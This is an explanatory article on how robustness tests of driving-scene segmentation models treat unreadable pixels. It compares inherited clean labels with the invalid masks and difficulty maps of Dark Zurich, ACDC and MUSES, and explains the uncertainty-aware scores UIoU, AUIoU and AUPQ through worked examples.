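# Invalid-region masks versus inherited clean labels in robustness tests of driving-scene segmentation

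## What a robustness score assumes about its labels

Semantic segmentation is the task of assigning one class, such as road or person, to every pixel of an image. A self-driving car can use the result as a map of what is in front of its camera. Researchers train neural networks for this task on photographs that people have labelled by hand, region by region. They then score a network by comparing its output with hand-drawn labels, called the ground truth, on photographs not used in training.

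Most of the photographs show good weather. Fog, darkness, rain and snow make the segmentation worse, and researchers want to know by how much because cars have to drive in these conditions. This is hard to measure because bad weather can also hide part of a scene so completely that nobody could tell from the image what is there. Research groups differ on what the ground truth should contain in those regions, and their choice changes the score.

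### Cityscapes and mIoU

The usual starting point is Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 cities, most of them in Germany. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes 5,000 finely labelled images, split into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for a test set whose labels the organisers withhold. Annotators used 30 classes, but only the 19 common enough to evaluate count towards the score. These include road, sidewalk, building, rider, train and bicycle. According to Cityscapes' *dataset overview*, the images were taken in daytime, in good or medium weather. Cordts and colleagues avoided heavy rain and snow because they thought such conditions needed specialised techniques and datasets of their own.

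Even in good weather, the correct label for some pixels is uncertain. Two annotators who independently labelled the same 30 images agreed on 96 percent of pixels. Agreement rose to 98 percent when Cordts and colleagues left out the pixels that either annotator had marked "void", the label for anything unclear. Void pixels are not used in training or scoring.

The standard score is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class it takes three counts over the whole test set: true positives (TP, pixels of the class that the model labels correctly), false positives (FP, pixels that the model wrongly gives to the class) and false negatives (FN, pixels of the class that the model gives to something else). Then

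IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

and mIoU is the average over classes. Take a toy image of 100 pixels, with 70 of road, 20 of building and 10 of person. A model labels the building correctly. It finds 4 of the 10 person pixels and calls the other 6 road, and it also mistakes 2 road pixels for a person.

| Class | TP | FP | FN | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 68 | 6 | 2 | 68/76 = 89.5% |
| Building | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20/20 = 100% |
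| Person | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4/12 = 33.3% |

The mIoU is 74.3 percent, although the model labelled 92 of the 100 pixels correctly. Every class has the same weight regardless of its size, so mistakes on a small object lower the score sharply. If the model had labelled the six missed pixels correctly, its mIoU would have been 93.5 percent.

### What a robustness test does

Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, test robustness by training a model on clean data and then validating it on corrupted data. The corrupted images can be photographs taken on a foggy street, or clear photographs to which a computer has added noise, blur or artificial fog. Either way, the researcher compares the model's scores on clean and corrupted images and treats the drop as the model's weakness. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve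 Corruption Benchmarks*, divide the accuracy on corrupted images by the accuracy on clean ones. A model that scores 80 on clean images and 60 on foggy ones would have a robustness of 0.75.

This reading rests on an assumption about the labels, which is easiest to see in the formula that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, give for whole-image classification. Let x be a clean image, y its label, f the model and c a corruption such as fog. Corruption robustness is the average, over corruptions, of the probability

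P( f(c(x)) = y ).

The corruption changes the image x but not its label y. Laugros and colleagues similarly define common corruptions as ones that "change the appearance of images without changing their semantic content". This is plainly right for a slightly brighter photograph of a street, since everyone can still name every object in it. Thick fog doesn't change which objects are in the street, but it may change the semantic content of the photograph by hiding some of them.

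Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often obscures an object's class more than a change of brightness does. They adjust for this by dividing each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. This puts easy and hard corruptions on a common scale, but it does not separate images in which the object is still recognisable from those in which it is not.

Kamann and Rother, who applied most of these corruptions to segmentation, did alter the ground truth in one case, when they simulated the barrel distortion of a camera lens. They warped the labels along with the image because the distortion had shifted the objects.

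### A pedestrian in the dark

A night image might show a street with a lamp on the left and none on the right, and a pedestrian on the right-hand sidewalk, in the black part of the picture. If the model labels that whole area "sidewalk", the pedestrian's pixels count in the mIoU as false negatives for person and false positives for sidewalk.

One possibility is that the pedestrian is faintly visible, and someone who studied the picture for a few seconds would find the outline of a coat. In that case the model has failed, and a better model or better training data could correct the error.

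Or perhaps the camera recorded nothing that distinguishes the pedestrian from an empty sidewalk, so the empty street would have produced the same image. A model that gives one output per image cannot be right about both scenes. Suppose that one in twenty such black patches hides a pedestrian and the other nineteen show only sidewalk. If the model has to name a class, its best answer is "sidewalk", which is wrong one time in twenty. No change of architecture or training will improve on that, because the input doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two scenes apart.

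The mIoU does not separate errors caused by lost information from errors caused by the model's weakness. If some of the drop between day and night comes from lost information, the drop overstates the model's weakness by an amount that can't be determined from the score alone.

In practice the two are hard to separate. Pixel values may contain differences too small for the eye to see, and the surroundings can narrow the possibilities. A black area above the rooftops, for example, is almost certainly sky. Dataset builders rely on human judgement. *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2019) calls a region invalid when even humans cannot determine its content, and names underexposure, noise and motion blur as causes. *MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024) adds raindrops on the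 lens. An invalid region, then, is a part of an image whose class a human annotator cannot determine from that image alone. The definition is limited to that one image because a daytime photograph of the same place may clearly show what cannot be seen in the night image.

### Three treatments of an unreadable pixel

The simplest treatment is to leave the pixel unlabelled, as Cityscapes does with its void label. Foggy Driving, a test set of 101 real foggy scenes that Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) presented in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, follows the same rule. If the six missed pixels of the toy image lay in darkness and the annotator left them blank, the IoU would rise to 4/6 for person and 68/70 for road, and the mIoU would rise from 74.3 to 87.9 percent. The model would no longer be penalised for missing what the image does not show, but the score would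 also ignore anything else it predicted in those pixels.

This treatment depends on annotators leaving gaps instead of guessing. Annotators labelled the night images in BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, by the same procedure as the daytime ones. Sakaridis and colleagues inspected the 345 night images for their 2019 paper and found severe labelling errors in about 70 percent of them, often in the dark regions. Annotators had, for instance, labelled sky as building.

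A second treatment keeps the true label and adds no mark. The true label must come from another source, which for synthetic degradation is the clear original image. The degraded copy inherits the original's label unchanged, and this inherited label is called a "clean label". Kamann and Rother's corrupted Cityscapes images use clean labels, as does Foggy Cityscapes, the simulated-fog dataset from the 2017 paper. Under this treatment, the toy model's score stays at 74.3 percent.

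Tests on real photographs can also use clean labels. *WeatherProof* (2023) describes pairs of photographs, one in clear weather and one in bad, where the scene changes so little between them that both can share one set of labels. *A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge* (2026), a competition entry, still uses the dataset and presents it as a more controlled and realistic benchmark for segmentation in bad weather.

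The remaining option is to keep the label and mark the pixel as invalid. Three datasets of real driving scenes do this. They are Dark Zurich, the night dataset from the 2019 paper; ACDC (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), which has images of fog, night, rain and snow; and MUSES, which adds other sensors to the camera. Their annotators could consult material that the model does not get, such as a photograph of the same place in good conditions. Each image has class labels and a map of where the annotator could not have read those labels from the image alone. In Dark Zurich and ACDC this map is a binary invalid mask, while in MUSES it is a difficulty map with three levels. ACDC also uses the first treatment, leaving pixels unlabelled if they stay unclear even with the extra material.

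Marking a pixel as invalid does not change the plain mIoU. Invalid pixels that have a label in ACDC count like any others, so the toy model would again score 74.3 percent. The mask affects only a separate score, which credits a model for low confidence in the marked regions. Anyone who reports ACDC results in plain mIoU, as *LiDSeg* (2026) does, is in effect using the second treatment on real images.

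### Two positions and what divides them

If a segmentation model flags the black part of an image as unreadable, the driving system that uses its output has a chance to avoid the fatal consequences of a wrong answer there. Sakaridis and colleagues give the example of a missed pedestrian. They argue that a robust model should be uncertain in invalid regions and confident elsewhere, and that a sound evaluation should reward it for that. Leaving the invalid regions out of the test would remove that reward, while scoring them on class alone would reward a lucky guess but not a justified warning. The test therefore has to include these regions and use a mask to identify them as invalid.

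Those who use clean labels can reply that the street has not changed. The pedestrian is there whether or not the camera captured them, and a car that fails to detect them is dangerous whatever the cause. Fixed labels also make for a more controlled experiment. *WeatherProof* attributes any performance gap between its paired images to the weather, since almost nothing else differs, and a second paper on the dataset, *WeatherProof* (2024), points out that the clear and adverse frames of ACDC differ in the underlying scene. With synthetic corruption, the scene is identical by construction. Reusing labels also saves annotation time. Annotating one ACDC image took 3.3 hours on average, whereas a corrupted copy of a Cityscapes image keeps the original's labels, which is how Kamann and Rother could test on almost 400,000 images from three datasets. Researchers can also set the severity of synthetic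 corruption, which they can't do with real fog.

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool have used both practices, building Foggy Cityscapes with unmarked clean labels in 2017 and Dark Zurich with invalid masks two years later. The choice between them depends on whether a label is a fair target where nobody can see the object, and whether scores on synthetic images predict scores on real ones. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) examines the second question by testing Cityscapes-trained models on both corrupted images and ACDC.

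Whether a robustness test is fair and whether it is useful are separate questions. Suppose that unreadable pixels lowered every model's score by the same ten points. The test would be unfair because it would overstate every model's drop, but the ranking would be unaffected, so an engineer could still use it to choose between models. Conversely, a benchmark could exclude every unreadable pixel but simulate fog so unrealistically that its scores don't indicate how models perform in real fog.

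## How annotators label and mark what they cannot see

An annotator who has only a night photograph to work from can either guess at the dark parts or leave them blank. Wrong guesses distort test scores on the night images of BDD100K, most of which Sakaridis and colleagues judged unsuitable for evaluation. Where an annotator has labelled the night sky as building, a model loses points for recognising the sky and gains them for repeating the mistake. The labels don't show which regions were guessed, so users of the dataset can't exclude the bad ones.

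Few alternatives existed at the time. WildDash, a test set built around visual hazards, had 13 night images with fine labels. Nighttime Driving had 50 with coarse outlines, and Raincouver had 95 labeled with only three classes.

Sakaridis and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks such as Cityscapes for leaving the dark parts of images unlabeled, which excludes those parts from the test. To label them without guessing, their annotators use privileged information, meaning material that the model does not see.

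Sakaridis and colleagues base their invalid mask on WildDash's "negative test case", a whole image that a model should reject. They apply the idea to regions within an image because a night photograph can show a lit shopfront next to a black driveway.

Brödermann and colleagues make a more theoretical case for MUSES. They treat careful human annotation as the gold standard and attribute any remaining uncertainty to the image itself, so they consider that uncertainty irreducible. If an annotator needed a laser scan or a video to identify an object, the camera image alone does not justify the label, and a model given only that image should not be confident about it. They limit this argument to camera-only models, since a model that also receives the laser scan may have good grounds for confidence. The argument depends on the premise that people can extract all the information an image contains.

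### Two looks at each image

All three datasets have the annotator look at an image twice, first alone and then with help.

For Dark Zurich, the researchers drove several laps through separate parts of the city with a camera on the windshield. They repeated each lap during the same day, from daylight through twilight into night. They used GPS readings to match each night image with a daytime image taken from almost the same spot and facing the same way. They reserved one lap for testing and took an image from it every 50 metres or 20 seconds, whichever came first.

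The annotator first sees only the night image. She marks as valid every region that she can "unquestionably assign" to one of the 19 Cityscapes classes, or that she can tell belongs to none of them. She marks the rest as invalid. In the mask, valid pixels are 0 and invalid pixels are 1.

She then receives the daytime image and draws the class labels with both images in view. She may label a black area as building because the daytime image shows a building there, but the area stays invalid in the mask. She marks the invalid areas first because, after seeing the street by day, she could hardly judge what she would have recognised without the daytime image.

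The two images never line up exactly because the car was not in precisely the same position on both drives. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore had annotators draw coarse outlines in the invalid regions and leave unlabelled strips along the edges, so that no pixel would get a wrong class. Anything that stays unclear even with the daytime image gets no label and is excluded from the evaluation, as are objects outside the 19 classes.

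ACDC extends the method to fog, rain and snow, and produces the mask differently. In stage 1, an annotator drafts class labels from the bad-weather image alone and leaves blank any pixel whose class is in doubt. In stage 2, the annotator fills gaps and corrects mistakes with the help of a clear daytime image of the same place and the video from which the bad-weather image came. The mask is derived from the two sets of labels, not drawn by hand. A pixel is invalid if its label changed between the stages and valid otherwise. Sakaridis and colleagues show a snowy scene in which the stage 1 draft has a blank area in the lower right corner, which the annotator labeled "road" after seeing the place without snow.

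Under this rule, corrected mistakes also count as invalid. That often makes sense, because an annotator who was sure of a wrong answer may have been misled by the image. But the rule also covers slips, such as a traffic sign the annotator overlooked but would have found by checking the same image again. These cases are probably rare. In their appendix, Sakaridis and colleagues describe the invalid pixels as ones that had no label after stage 1, which suggests that few were corrections.

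MUSES gives annotators the most extra information for their second look, in stage 2. They can consult enhanced versions of the original image, neighbouring video frames and a recording of a drive along the same route in good conditions. They can also use data from two other sensors on the recording car: a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and an event camera, which registers changes in brightness and can handle much stronger contrast than an ordinary camera. The car also had a radar, but Brödermann and colleagues do not list it among the annotators' aids.

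The MUSES labels also separate individual objects, such as one parked car from the next, so annotators can be unsure in two ways. They may not know what something is, or they may know that it is a car but not which car a pixel belongs to. The difficulty map therefore has three levels:

- *Not difficult*: the class and the individual object are the same after both stages.
- *Difficult instance*: the class is the same, but the individual object changed or remains unknown.
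- *Difficult class*: the class changed, or the annotator never determined it.

Only the "difficult class" level corresponds to an invalid region, and only loosely. A pixel that nobody could identify after stage 2 counts as difficult in MUSES, but in ACDC it counts as unlabelled rather than invalid. The table shows how each dataset treats a pixel's class.

| Image alone | With extra material | Dark Zurich | ACDC | MUSES |
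|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | Same class | Labelled, valid | Labelled, valid | Labelled, class not difficult |
| Not recognised | Recognised | Labelled, invalid | Labelled, invalid | Labelled, difficult class |
| Recognised wrongly | Corrected | Labelled, valid | Labelled, invalid | Labelled, difficult class |
| Not recognised | Still not recognised | Unlabelled | Unlabelled | Unlabelled, difficult class |

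### What the extra material can reveal

A daytime photograph shows the walls, kerbs and trees that are still there at night, but not who was standing on the sidewalk when the night image was taken. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore describe the daytime image as revealing *static* content.

This limits what Dark Zurich can record about the missed pedestrian, the example that motivates the whole approach. If a pedestrian is completely hidden in the dark, the annotator sees a black patch in the nighttime image and an empty sidewalk in the daytime one, and may well label the patch "sidewalk". That label would be wrong, and a model that predicted "sidewalk" would be scored as correct. The mask would still be right, because the annotator marked the patch invalid before seeing the daytime image, so in such places the mask is more trustworthy than the class label.

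The video in ACDC partly solves this, because a person in shadow in one frame may have passed under a street lamp a second earlier. The lidar in MUSES helps more, since it scans the scene at nearly the same moment as the camera and works in the dark. After stage 2, the MUSES labels contained about 1.5 times as many individual objects as after stage 1.

Lidar works less well in fog, however. Brödermann and colleagues report that 43.4 percent of the annotated objects in fog had fewer than ten lidar points on them, and 22.3 percent had none. Foggy MUSES images average about two annotated objects, compared with more than nine in clear weather. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the difficulty of identifying objects in fog and partly to heavy fog occurring mostly in the countryside, where there is less traffic.

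Time also affects what gets a label. ACDC annotators had 20 minutes per image for stage 2, not counting quality control, and were instructed to start with traffic participants and with distant or unclear objects that the weather had affected most. An unlabeled pixel in ACDC may therefore mean that nobody could identify the object, or that the annotator ran out of time before reaching it. For MUSES, drawing the stage 2 labels took between 45 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes on average, depending on how hard the scene was.

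Brödermann and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the labels from the second look are accurate. They trained the same network, Mask2Former, once on the stage 1 labels and once on the final ones, and tested both versions on ACDC. The version trained on the final labels scored 72.0 percent mIoU, and the other scored 70.0 percent. If the added labels had been mostly guesses, they probably would not have helped on a different dataset. The test is not fully independent, because ACDC comes from the same research group and uses a similar protocol, so its labels could share the same biases.

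### How much annotators could not read

The 2019 Dark Zurich test set has 151 night images. Annotators gave a class to 272.2 million pixels and marked 56.7 million of these, about 21 percent, as invalid. At 1,920 by 1,080 pixels per image, the set has about 313 million pixels, so about 13 percent have no label. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2020) later added 50 images, bringing the annotated set to 201.

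ACDC is far larger, with 1,006 night images and 1,000 each of fog, rain and snow. Of its 8.3 billion pixels, 84.93 percent are valid, 7.54 percent are labelled but invalid, and 7.53 percent are unlabelled. So annotators left about 15 percent of the pixels blank in stage 1, then used the extra material to label half of those.

A comparison with Dark Zurich has to leave out unlabelled pixels. Invalid pixels make up 8.2 percent of the labelled pixels in ACDC, against 21 percent in Dark Zurich. The difference is not surprising, since three quarters of the ACDC images show daytime scenes. Sakaridis and colleagues report the invalid share by class, but not by weather condition. For most classes it is above 5 percent.

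Brödermann and colleagues report that 24.5 percent of pixels in MUSES, which has 2,500 annotated images, are difficult in class. This figure includes pixels that never received a label. A table in their appendix gives the same quantity as 23.5 percent, or 10.4 percent when the unlabelled pixels are excluded. The 10.4 percent figure is the one to compare with ACDC's 8.2 percent.

| MUSES images | Difficult class, all pixels | Difficult class, without unlabelled pixels |
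|---|---|---|
| Clear | 14.0% | 5.0% |
| Rain | 22.7% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| Fog | 40.7% | 18.6% |
| Day, all weather | 10.1% | 5.9% |
| Night, all weather | 43.6% | 17.1% |
| All | 23.5% | 10.4% |

The weather rows combine day and night images. A third of the "clear" images are night scenes, which probably explains why as many as 14 percent of their pixels are difficult.

Fog and darkness are the worst conditions. The night figure of 17.1 percent is fairly close to the 21 percent in Dark Zurich, although MUSES used a different camera and gave its annotators more help. Annotators seem to need more than the image for about one in five or six of the night-scene pixels they can label.

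These shares come from more severe conditions than ordinary driving. For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the stretches of video with intense fog, rain, snow or darkness, because they wanted images as different as possible from clear-weather ones. A random sample of rainy drives would presumably contain a smaller share of invalid pixels.

The share also varies between classes. In MUSES, 3.4 percent of the labelled road and car pixels are difficult in class, compared with 16.6 percent for people, 21.3 percent for sky, 21.6 percent for bicycles, and 37.2 percent for terrain, which covers grass and similar ground. mIoU gives every class the same weight, so bicycles count as much as the road even though they cover a tiny part of most images. A dataset-wide share of 10 percent can therefore understate how much the unreadable pixels influence the score.

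### How far annotators agree

An invalid mask records one person's judgement, so it matters whether another person would have drawn the same one. For Dark Zurich, Sakaridis and colleagues had two different people annotate each of 20 images. The two versions agreed on the class of 93.5 percent of the labelled pixels, not far below the 96 percent that Cordts and colleagues measured on the daytime images of Cityscapes. The invalid masks agreed on 95 percent.

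The figure for the masks is a little flattering because most pixels are plainly valid. If two annotators each marked a random 21 percent of the pixels as invalid, they would already agree on

0.21² + 0.79² ≈ 0.67,

or 67 percent, so 95 percent is still far better than chance. But suppose that each annotator marked 21 percent and that they disagreed on 5 percent of all pixels. They would then have 18.5 percent in common, out of 23.5 percent that at least one of them had marked. The overlap is 18.5 / 23.5, or about 79 percent. By this estimate, roughly one in five of the pixels that either annotator called invalid was valid to the other. Some disagreement of this kind is hard to avoid when a lit street fades gradually into darkness and the annotator has to draw a line somewhere.

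A professional team annotated ACDC, and both the stage 1 draft and the final labels were checked for quality. In MUSES, a second annotator checked the first annotator's work for mistakes after each stage. This review often took as long as the drawing.

The instructions also affect the masks. ACDC annotators were told to be conservative, so they left a pixel blank unless they were certain of its class. This keeps out false labels but probably makes the invalid regions larger. An annotator who is fairly sure that a dark shape is a tree will leave it blank in stage 1, and if the daytime image confirms the tree, the pixels become invalid. Invalid regions therefore range from total blackness to shapes that most people would have guessed correctly.

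Annotating the 4,006 ACDC images took about 13,200 hours, at an average of 3.3 hours per image. MUSES took 11,827 hours, at an average of 4.6 hours per image, with a range from 3 hours for easy scenes to 8 hours 40 minutes for the hardest. Brödermann and colleagues say that the two stages each took half of that time.

### Which pixels ordinary mIoU counts

Ordinary mIoU counts invalid pixels that have labels on both Dark Zurich and ACDC. The masks affect only the separate confidence scores, which are UIoU for Dark Zurich, AUIoU for ACDC, and AUPQ for MUSES. AUPQ also considers individual objects.

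Ordinary mIoU on the original Dark Zurich test set therefore includes 56.7 million pixels that the annotators could not read from the image alone. Without the daytime images, careful annotators would have left these pixels unlabeled, which would have excluded them from the score. Privileged information makes the ordinary test harder, as Brödermann and colleagues confirmed for MUSES, where a model scored lower on the final labels than on the stage 1 labels.

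This complicates comparisons between datasets. HRNet, a segmentation network, scores 80.4 percent when trained and tested on Cityscapes and 75.0 percent when trained and tested on ACDC. Bad weather may not explain the whole 5.4-point gap, because the datasets also treat unclear pixels differently. Cityscapes leaves them out of its score, while ACDC includes about half of them, using labels that annotators based on other material. The two scores alone do not show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

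A single class can shift mIoU by several points, as sky does at night. Sakaridis and colleagues trained RefineNet, another network, only on Cityscapes and tested it on ACDC. Its IoU for sky was 96.6 percent on the rain images and 0.1 percent on the night images. Because mIoU averages 19 classes, this drop alone accounts for about 5 of the 23.6 points by which mIoU is lower at night than in rain.

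It would be a mistake to attribute those 5 points to lost information, because RefineNet's IoU for sky rose to 78.1 percent when Sakaridis and colleagues trained it on ACDC's own night images. The network had evidently learned what a night sky looks like, or at least where in the image to expect it. Many of these pixels were much harder for a model trained only on daytime streets than for one trained on night images.

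Researchers can use the mask to compute mIoU on valid pixels alone. Outside teams can do this for ACDC's 406 validation images, whose annotations are public, but not for its 2,000 test images, because the organisers withhold those annotations.

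## Scoring a model's confidence against the masks

Computing mIoU only on valid pixels avoids penalising a model for missing what nobody could see, but it also hides how the model behaves in the invalid regions. A network that confidently labels a black patch "sidewalk" gets the same score as one that marks the patch as uncertain. To distinguish between them, Sakaridis and colleagues introduced uncertainty-aware intersection over union (UIoU) in 2019, along with Dark Zurich.

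Under UIoU, a model may label any pixel "invalid" instead of assigning it a class. Ordinary networks have no "invalid" output, so the researchers derive one from the network's confidence. Most segmentation networks end in a softmax layer, which gives each pixel 19 probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1. The network picks the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The researchers set a threshold and count any pixel whose confidence falls below it as "invalid".

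With 19 classes, the highest probability is never less than 1/19, or about 5 percent, so a threshold of 1/19 leaves every answer unchanged. Higher thresholds turn more answers into "invalid". The network needs no extra class or retraining.

### Five kinds of pixel

For each class, UIoU uses the true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) of ordinary IoU, except that the answer "invalid" never counts as a false negative. It adds two sets of pixels that belong to the class:

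- *True invalids* (TI): pixels that the model calls invalid and the annotator marked as invalid.
- *False invalids* (FI): pixels that the model calls invalid but the annotator marked as valid.

Then

UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI).

If the model never labels a pixel "invalid", TI and FI are empty and UIoU equals IoU. The score for a test set is again the average over classes.

At an invalid pixel, a model gets full credit for either the correct class or the answer "invalid". Sakaridis and colleagues took this rule from WildDash and added a penalty for false invalids, which are valid pixels that the model labels invalid. Otherwise, a model could label every pixel invalid without being penalized.

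Suppose a class has 1,000 labelled pixels, 800 valid and 200 invalid. The model labels 720 of the valid pixels and 40 of the invalid pixels correctly. It also assigns the class to 100 pixels that belong to other classes. The IoU for the class is 760/1,100, or 69.1 percent.

Now the researcher applies a threshold. At the valid pixels, it flags 60 right answers and 30 wrong ones as invalid. At the invalid pixels, it flags 20 right answers and 150 wrong ones. For simplicity, suppose the 100 false positives stay. The table also shows two extreme cases, a model that flags exactly the invalid pixels and a model that flags every pixel.

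| | No threshold | Threshold | Exactly the invalid pixels flagged | Everything flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 760 | 680 | 720 | 0 |
| TI | 0 | 170 | 200 | 200 |
| FN | 240 | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| FI | 0 | 90 | 0 | 800 |
| FP | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| UIoU | 69.1% | 77.3% | 83.6% | 20.0% |

The threshold raises the score because it turns 150 wrong predictions at invalid pixels into true invalids, while losing only 60 correct predictions at valid pixels. The other 50 flagged pixels don't affect this class, because the 30 wrong predictions at valid pixels get no credit with or without the threshold, and the 20 correct predictions at invalid pixels get credit either way.

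A model that flags everything scores the invalid share of each class, here 20 percent. This floor can be high compared with the scores of real models. In the 2019 Dark Zurich test set, 21 percent of the labelled pixels are invalid, so a model that flagged everything would score 21 percent if the share were the same in every class. RefineNet trained on daytime Cityscapes images has an mIoU of only 28.5 percent on the same set.

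### When flagging pixels raises the score

Sakaridis and colleagues proved that answering "invalid" can improve a class's score if two conditions hold. The model must be less confident at every invalid pixel than at any valid pixel, and at least one invalid pixel must be a false negative or a false positive for the class. Some confidence threshold then gives the class a UIoU above its IoU.

To see why, let G be the number of labelled pixels that truly belong to the class. Each of them is a TP, FN, TI or FI, so the formula is the same as

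UIoU = (G − FN − FI) / (G + FP).

G does not depend on the threshold. If the threshold lies in the gap between the confidences at invalid pixels and those at valid pixels, the model flags all the invalid pixels and none of the valid ones, so FI is zero. Raising the threshold never creates a new wrong class prediction, so FN and FP cannot grow, and the second condition ensures that at least one of them shrinks. The score therefore rises, because either the numerator rises or the denominator falls.

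The published version sets the threshold at the lower edge of the gap. A pixel exactly at the threshold keeps its class, so a value inside the gap is safer.

A real network is unlikely to separate valid from invalid pixels this cleanly, so the theorem describes an ideal. Whether flagging helps an actual network depends on counts like those in the table. Sakaridis and colleagues plotted mean UIoU against the threshold on Dark Zurich for the daytime RefineNet and two versions of it adapted to night. One version used DMAda, an earlier method that also learns from twilight images, and the other used their own GCMA. Every curve peaked about 3 points above the plain mIoU. In 2020 they added MGCDA, an improved successor to GCMA, and reported a gain of 2 to 3 points.

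They conclude that these networks are generally less confident in invalid regions than in valid ones, even without being trained to tell them apart. That is plausible, but a rise in UIoU does not prove it, because the theorem's converse does not hold. UIoU can exceed IoU even on a test set with no invalid pixels.

In the 100-pixel toy image from the first section, the model mistook two road pixels for a person. Suppose that all 100 pixels are valid and that the model flags only those two as invalid. For road, they change from false negatives to false invalids, which lower the score by the same amount. For person, two false positives disappear, and the score rises from 4/12 to 4/10. The mean rises 2.2 points, from 74.3 to 76.5 percent, only because the model flagged two of its mistakes. Some of the gain on Dark Zurich could have arisen the same way, if the networks had low confidence where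 they were wrong, whether or not a person could read the image there.

Another reason to be cautious about the peaks is that the researchers found them on the test images. A developer would have to set the threshold beforehand and would probably miss the best value slightly.

The curves also show that the threshold can change which of two methods scores higher. Without a threshold, MGCDA has an mIoU of 42.5 percent and GCMA 42.0. MGCDA stays slightly ahead at low thresholds, but GCMA scores much better at high ones. Sakaridis and colleagues explain that MGCDA has relatively low confidence in valid regions, so a high threshold throws away many of its correct labels. All other pairs of methods keep the same order at every threshold.

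### One number for the whole curve

For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues reduced the curve to a single score, the average UIoU (AUIoU). Teams submit two maps for each image, one with the class of every pixel and one with a confidence between 0 and 1. The evaluation averages UIoU over many thresholds in that range. The confidence map need not come from the softmax layer, so a team can train a separate network to produce it.

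The ACDC paper tests three simple ways of filling in the confidence map. The first sets confidence to 1 everywhere, which never flags any pixels and makes AUIoU identical to IoU. The second uses the highest softmax probability. The third is an oracle that copies the true invalid mask, with confidence 0 at invalid pixels and 1 elsewhere. The results for the network DeepLabv3+, in percent, were as follows.

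| Confidence map | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 100% | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 | 70.0 |
| Softmax | 66.4 | 59.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| Mask oracle | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 73.3 |

The columns for single conditions come from networks trained on that condition only, and the last column from one network trained on all four.

Softmax confidence gave a worse score than constant certainty. The pattern was nearly the same for RefineNet and DeepLabv2. In 15 comparisons across the three networks, softmax scored better only once, by half a point with DeepLabv2 at night, and tied once.

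Training on the masks did not help either. Sakaridis and colleagues took a network with one output for classes and another for detecting outliers, and used ACDC's invalid masks to train the outlier output. They trained the network for 60 passes over all 1,600 training images. It reached an AUIoU of 52.0 percent, against 53.0 percent with constant confidence. This was a single attempt with a design from 2019, and a better one might succeed.

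Labelling an invalid pixel "invalid" earns the same credit as giving it the correct class, so the oracle's score equals the mIoU the network would have if it labelled every invalid pixel correctly. Subtracting the score with constant confidence therefore gives the mIoU the network loses through errors at invalid pixels, which plain mIoU does not show. For DeepLabv3+, the loss is 3.3 points overall, 7.9 at night, 4.4 in fog, and 1.5 each in rain and snow.

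Comparing scores with and without the errors at invalid pixels gives a rough idea of how much of the difficulty of night driving lies in regions that people cannot make out. DeepLabv3+ scores 14.3 points lower at night than in rain. Without those errors, the gap would be 7.9 points, so they account for about 45 percent of it. The same calculation gives 52 percent for RefineNet and 64 percent for DeepLabv2.

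Around half of the gap between night and rain comes from pixels that annotators marked as invalid. This doesn't mean that lost information causes half of the gap, because networks can learn to label some of these pixels from context, as RefineNet did with the night sky, and because the night and rain images show different scenes. The other half comes from pixels that annotators could read, so lost information can't explain those errors.

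Strictly speaking, a map could score higher than the oracle, which Sakaridis and colleagues call an upper bound. If it flagged the valid pixels that the network labels wrongly as well as the invalid pixels, it would remove the false positives without adding any penalty, as in the toy image. In the worked example, also flagging the 100 false positives would raise the class's score from 83.6 to 92 percent.

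AUIoU also combines the quality of the labels with the quality of the confidence map, and the labels can easily dominate. Over all four conditions, DeepLabv3+ with constant confidence scores 70.0 percent, while RefineNet scores 68.8 percent even with the mask oracle, which gives it a perfect map of the unreadable regions. At night the order reverses, with 59.2 percent for DeepLabv3+ and 61.1 percent for RefineNet. Comparing the models' own confidence maps requires looking at how much each model's score changes from constant confidence, which a ranking by AUIoU doesn't show.

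### AUPQ: the same idea for individual objects

MUSES extends the idea to panoptic segmentation, in which a model must also separate individual objects. The usual score is panoptic quality, or PQ, which counts segments instead of pixels. A segment is one object, such as a particular car, or the whole area of a class without countable objects, such as road. A predicted segment matches a true one if their IoU is above 0.5. Then

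PQ = (sum of the IoUs of matched pairs) / (TP + ½ FP + ½ FN),

where TP is the number of matched pairs, FP the number of predicted segments without a match, and FN the number of true segments without one.

Brödermann and colleagues have the model output two confidence maps, one for the class and one for the object. If class confidence is low at a pixel that the difficulty map lists as difficult in class, the pixel becomes a wild card. If it is low at an easy pixel, the pixel counts as wrong. When object confidence is low but the predicted class is right, the pixel becomes a wild card if the annotators had trouble with either the object or the class.

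The matching first ignores the wild cards, then replaces those inside matched segments with the true labels. A true segment still unmatched counts as found if wild cards cover more than half of it. The AUPQ is the average score over a 16 by 16 grid of threshold pairs.

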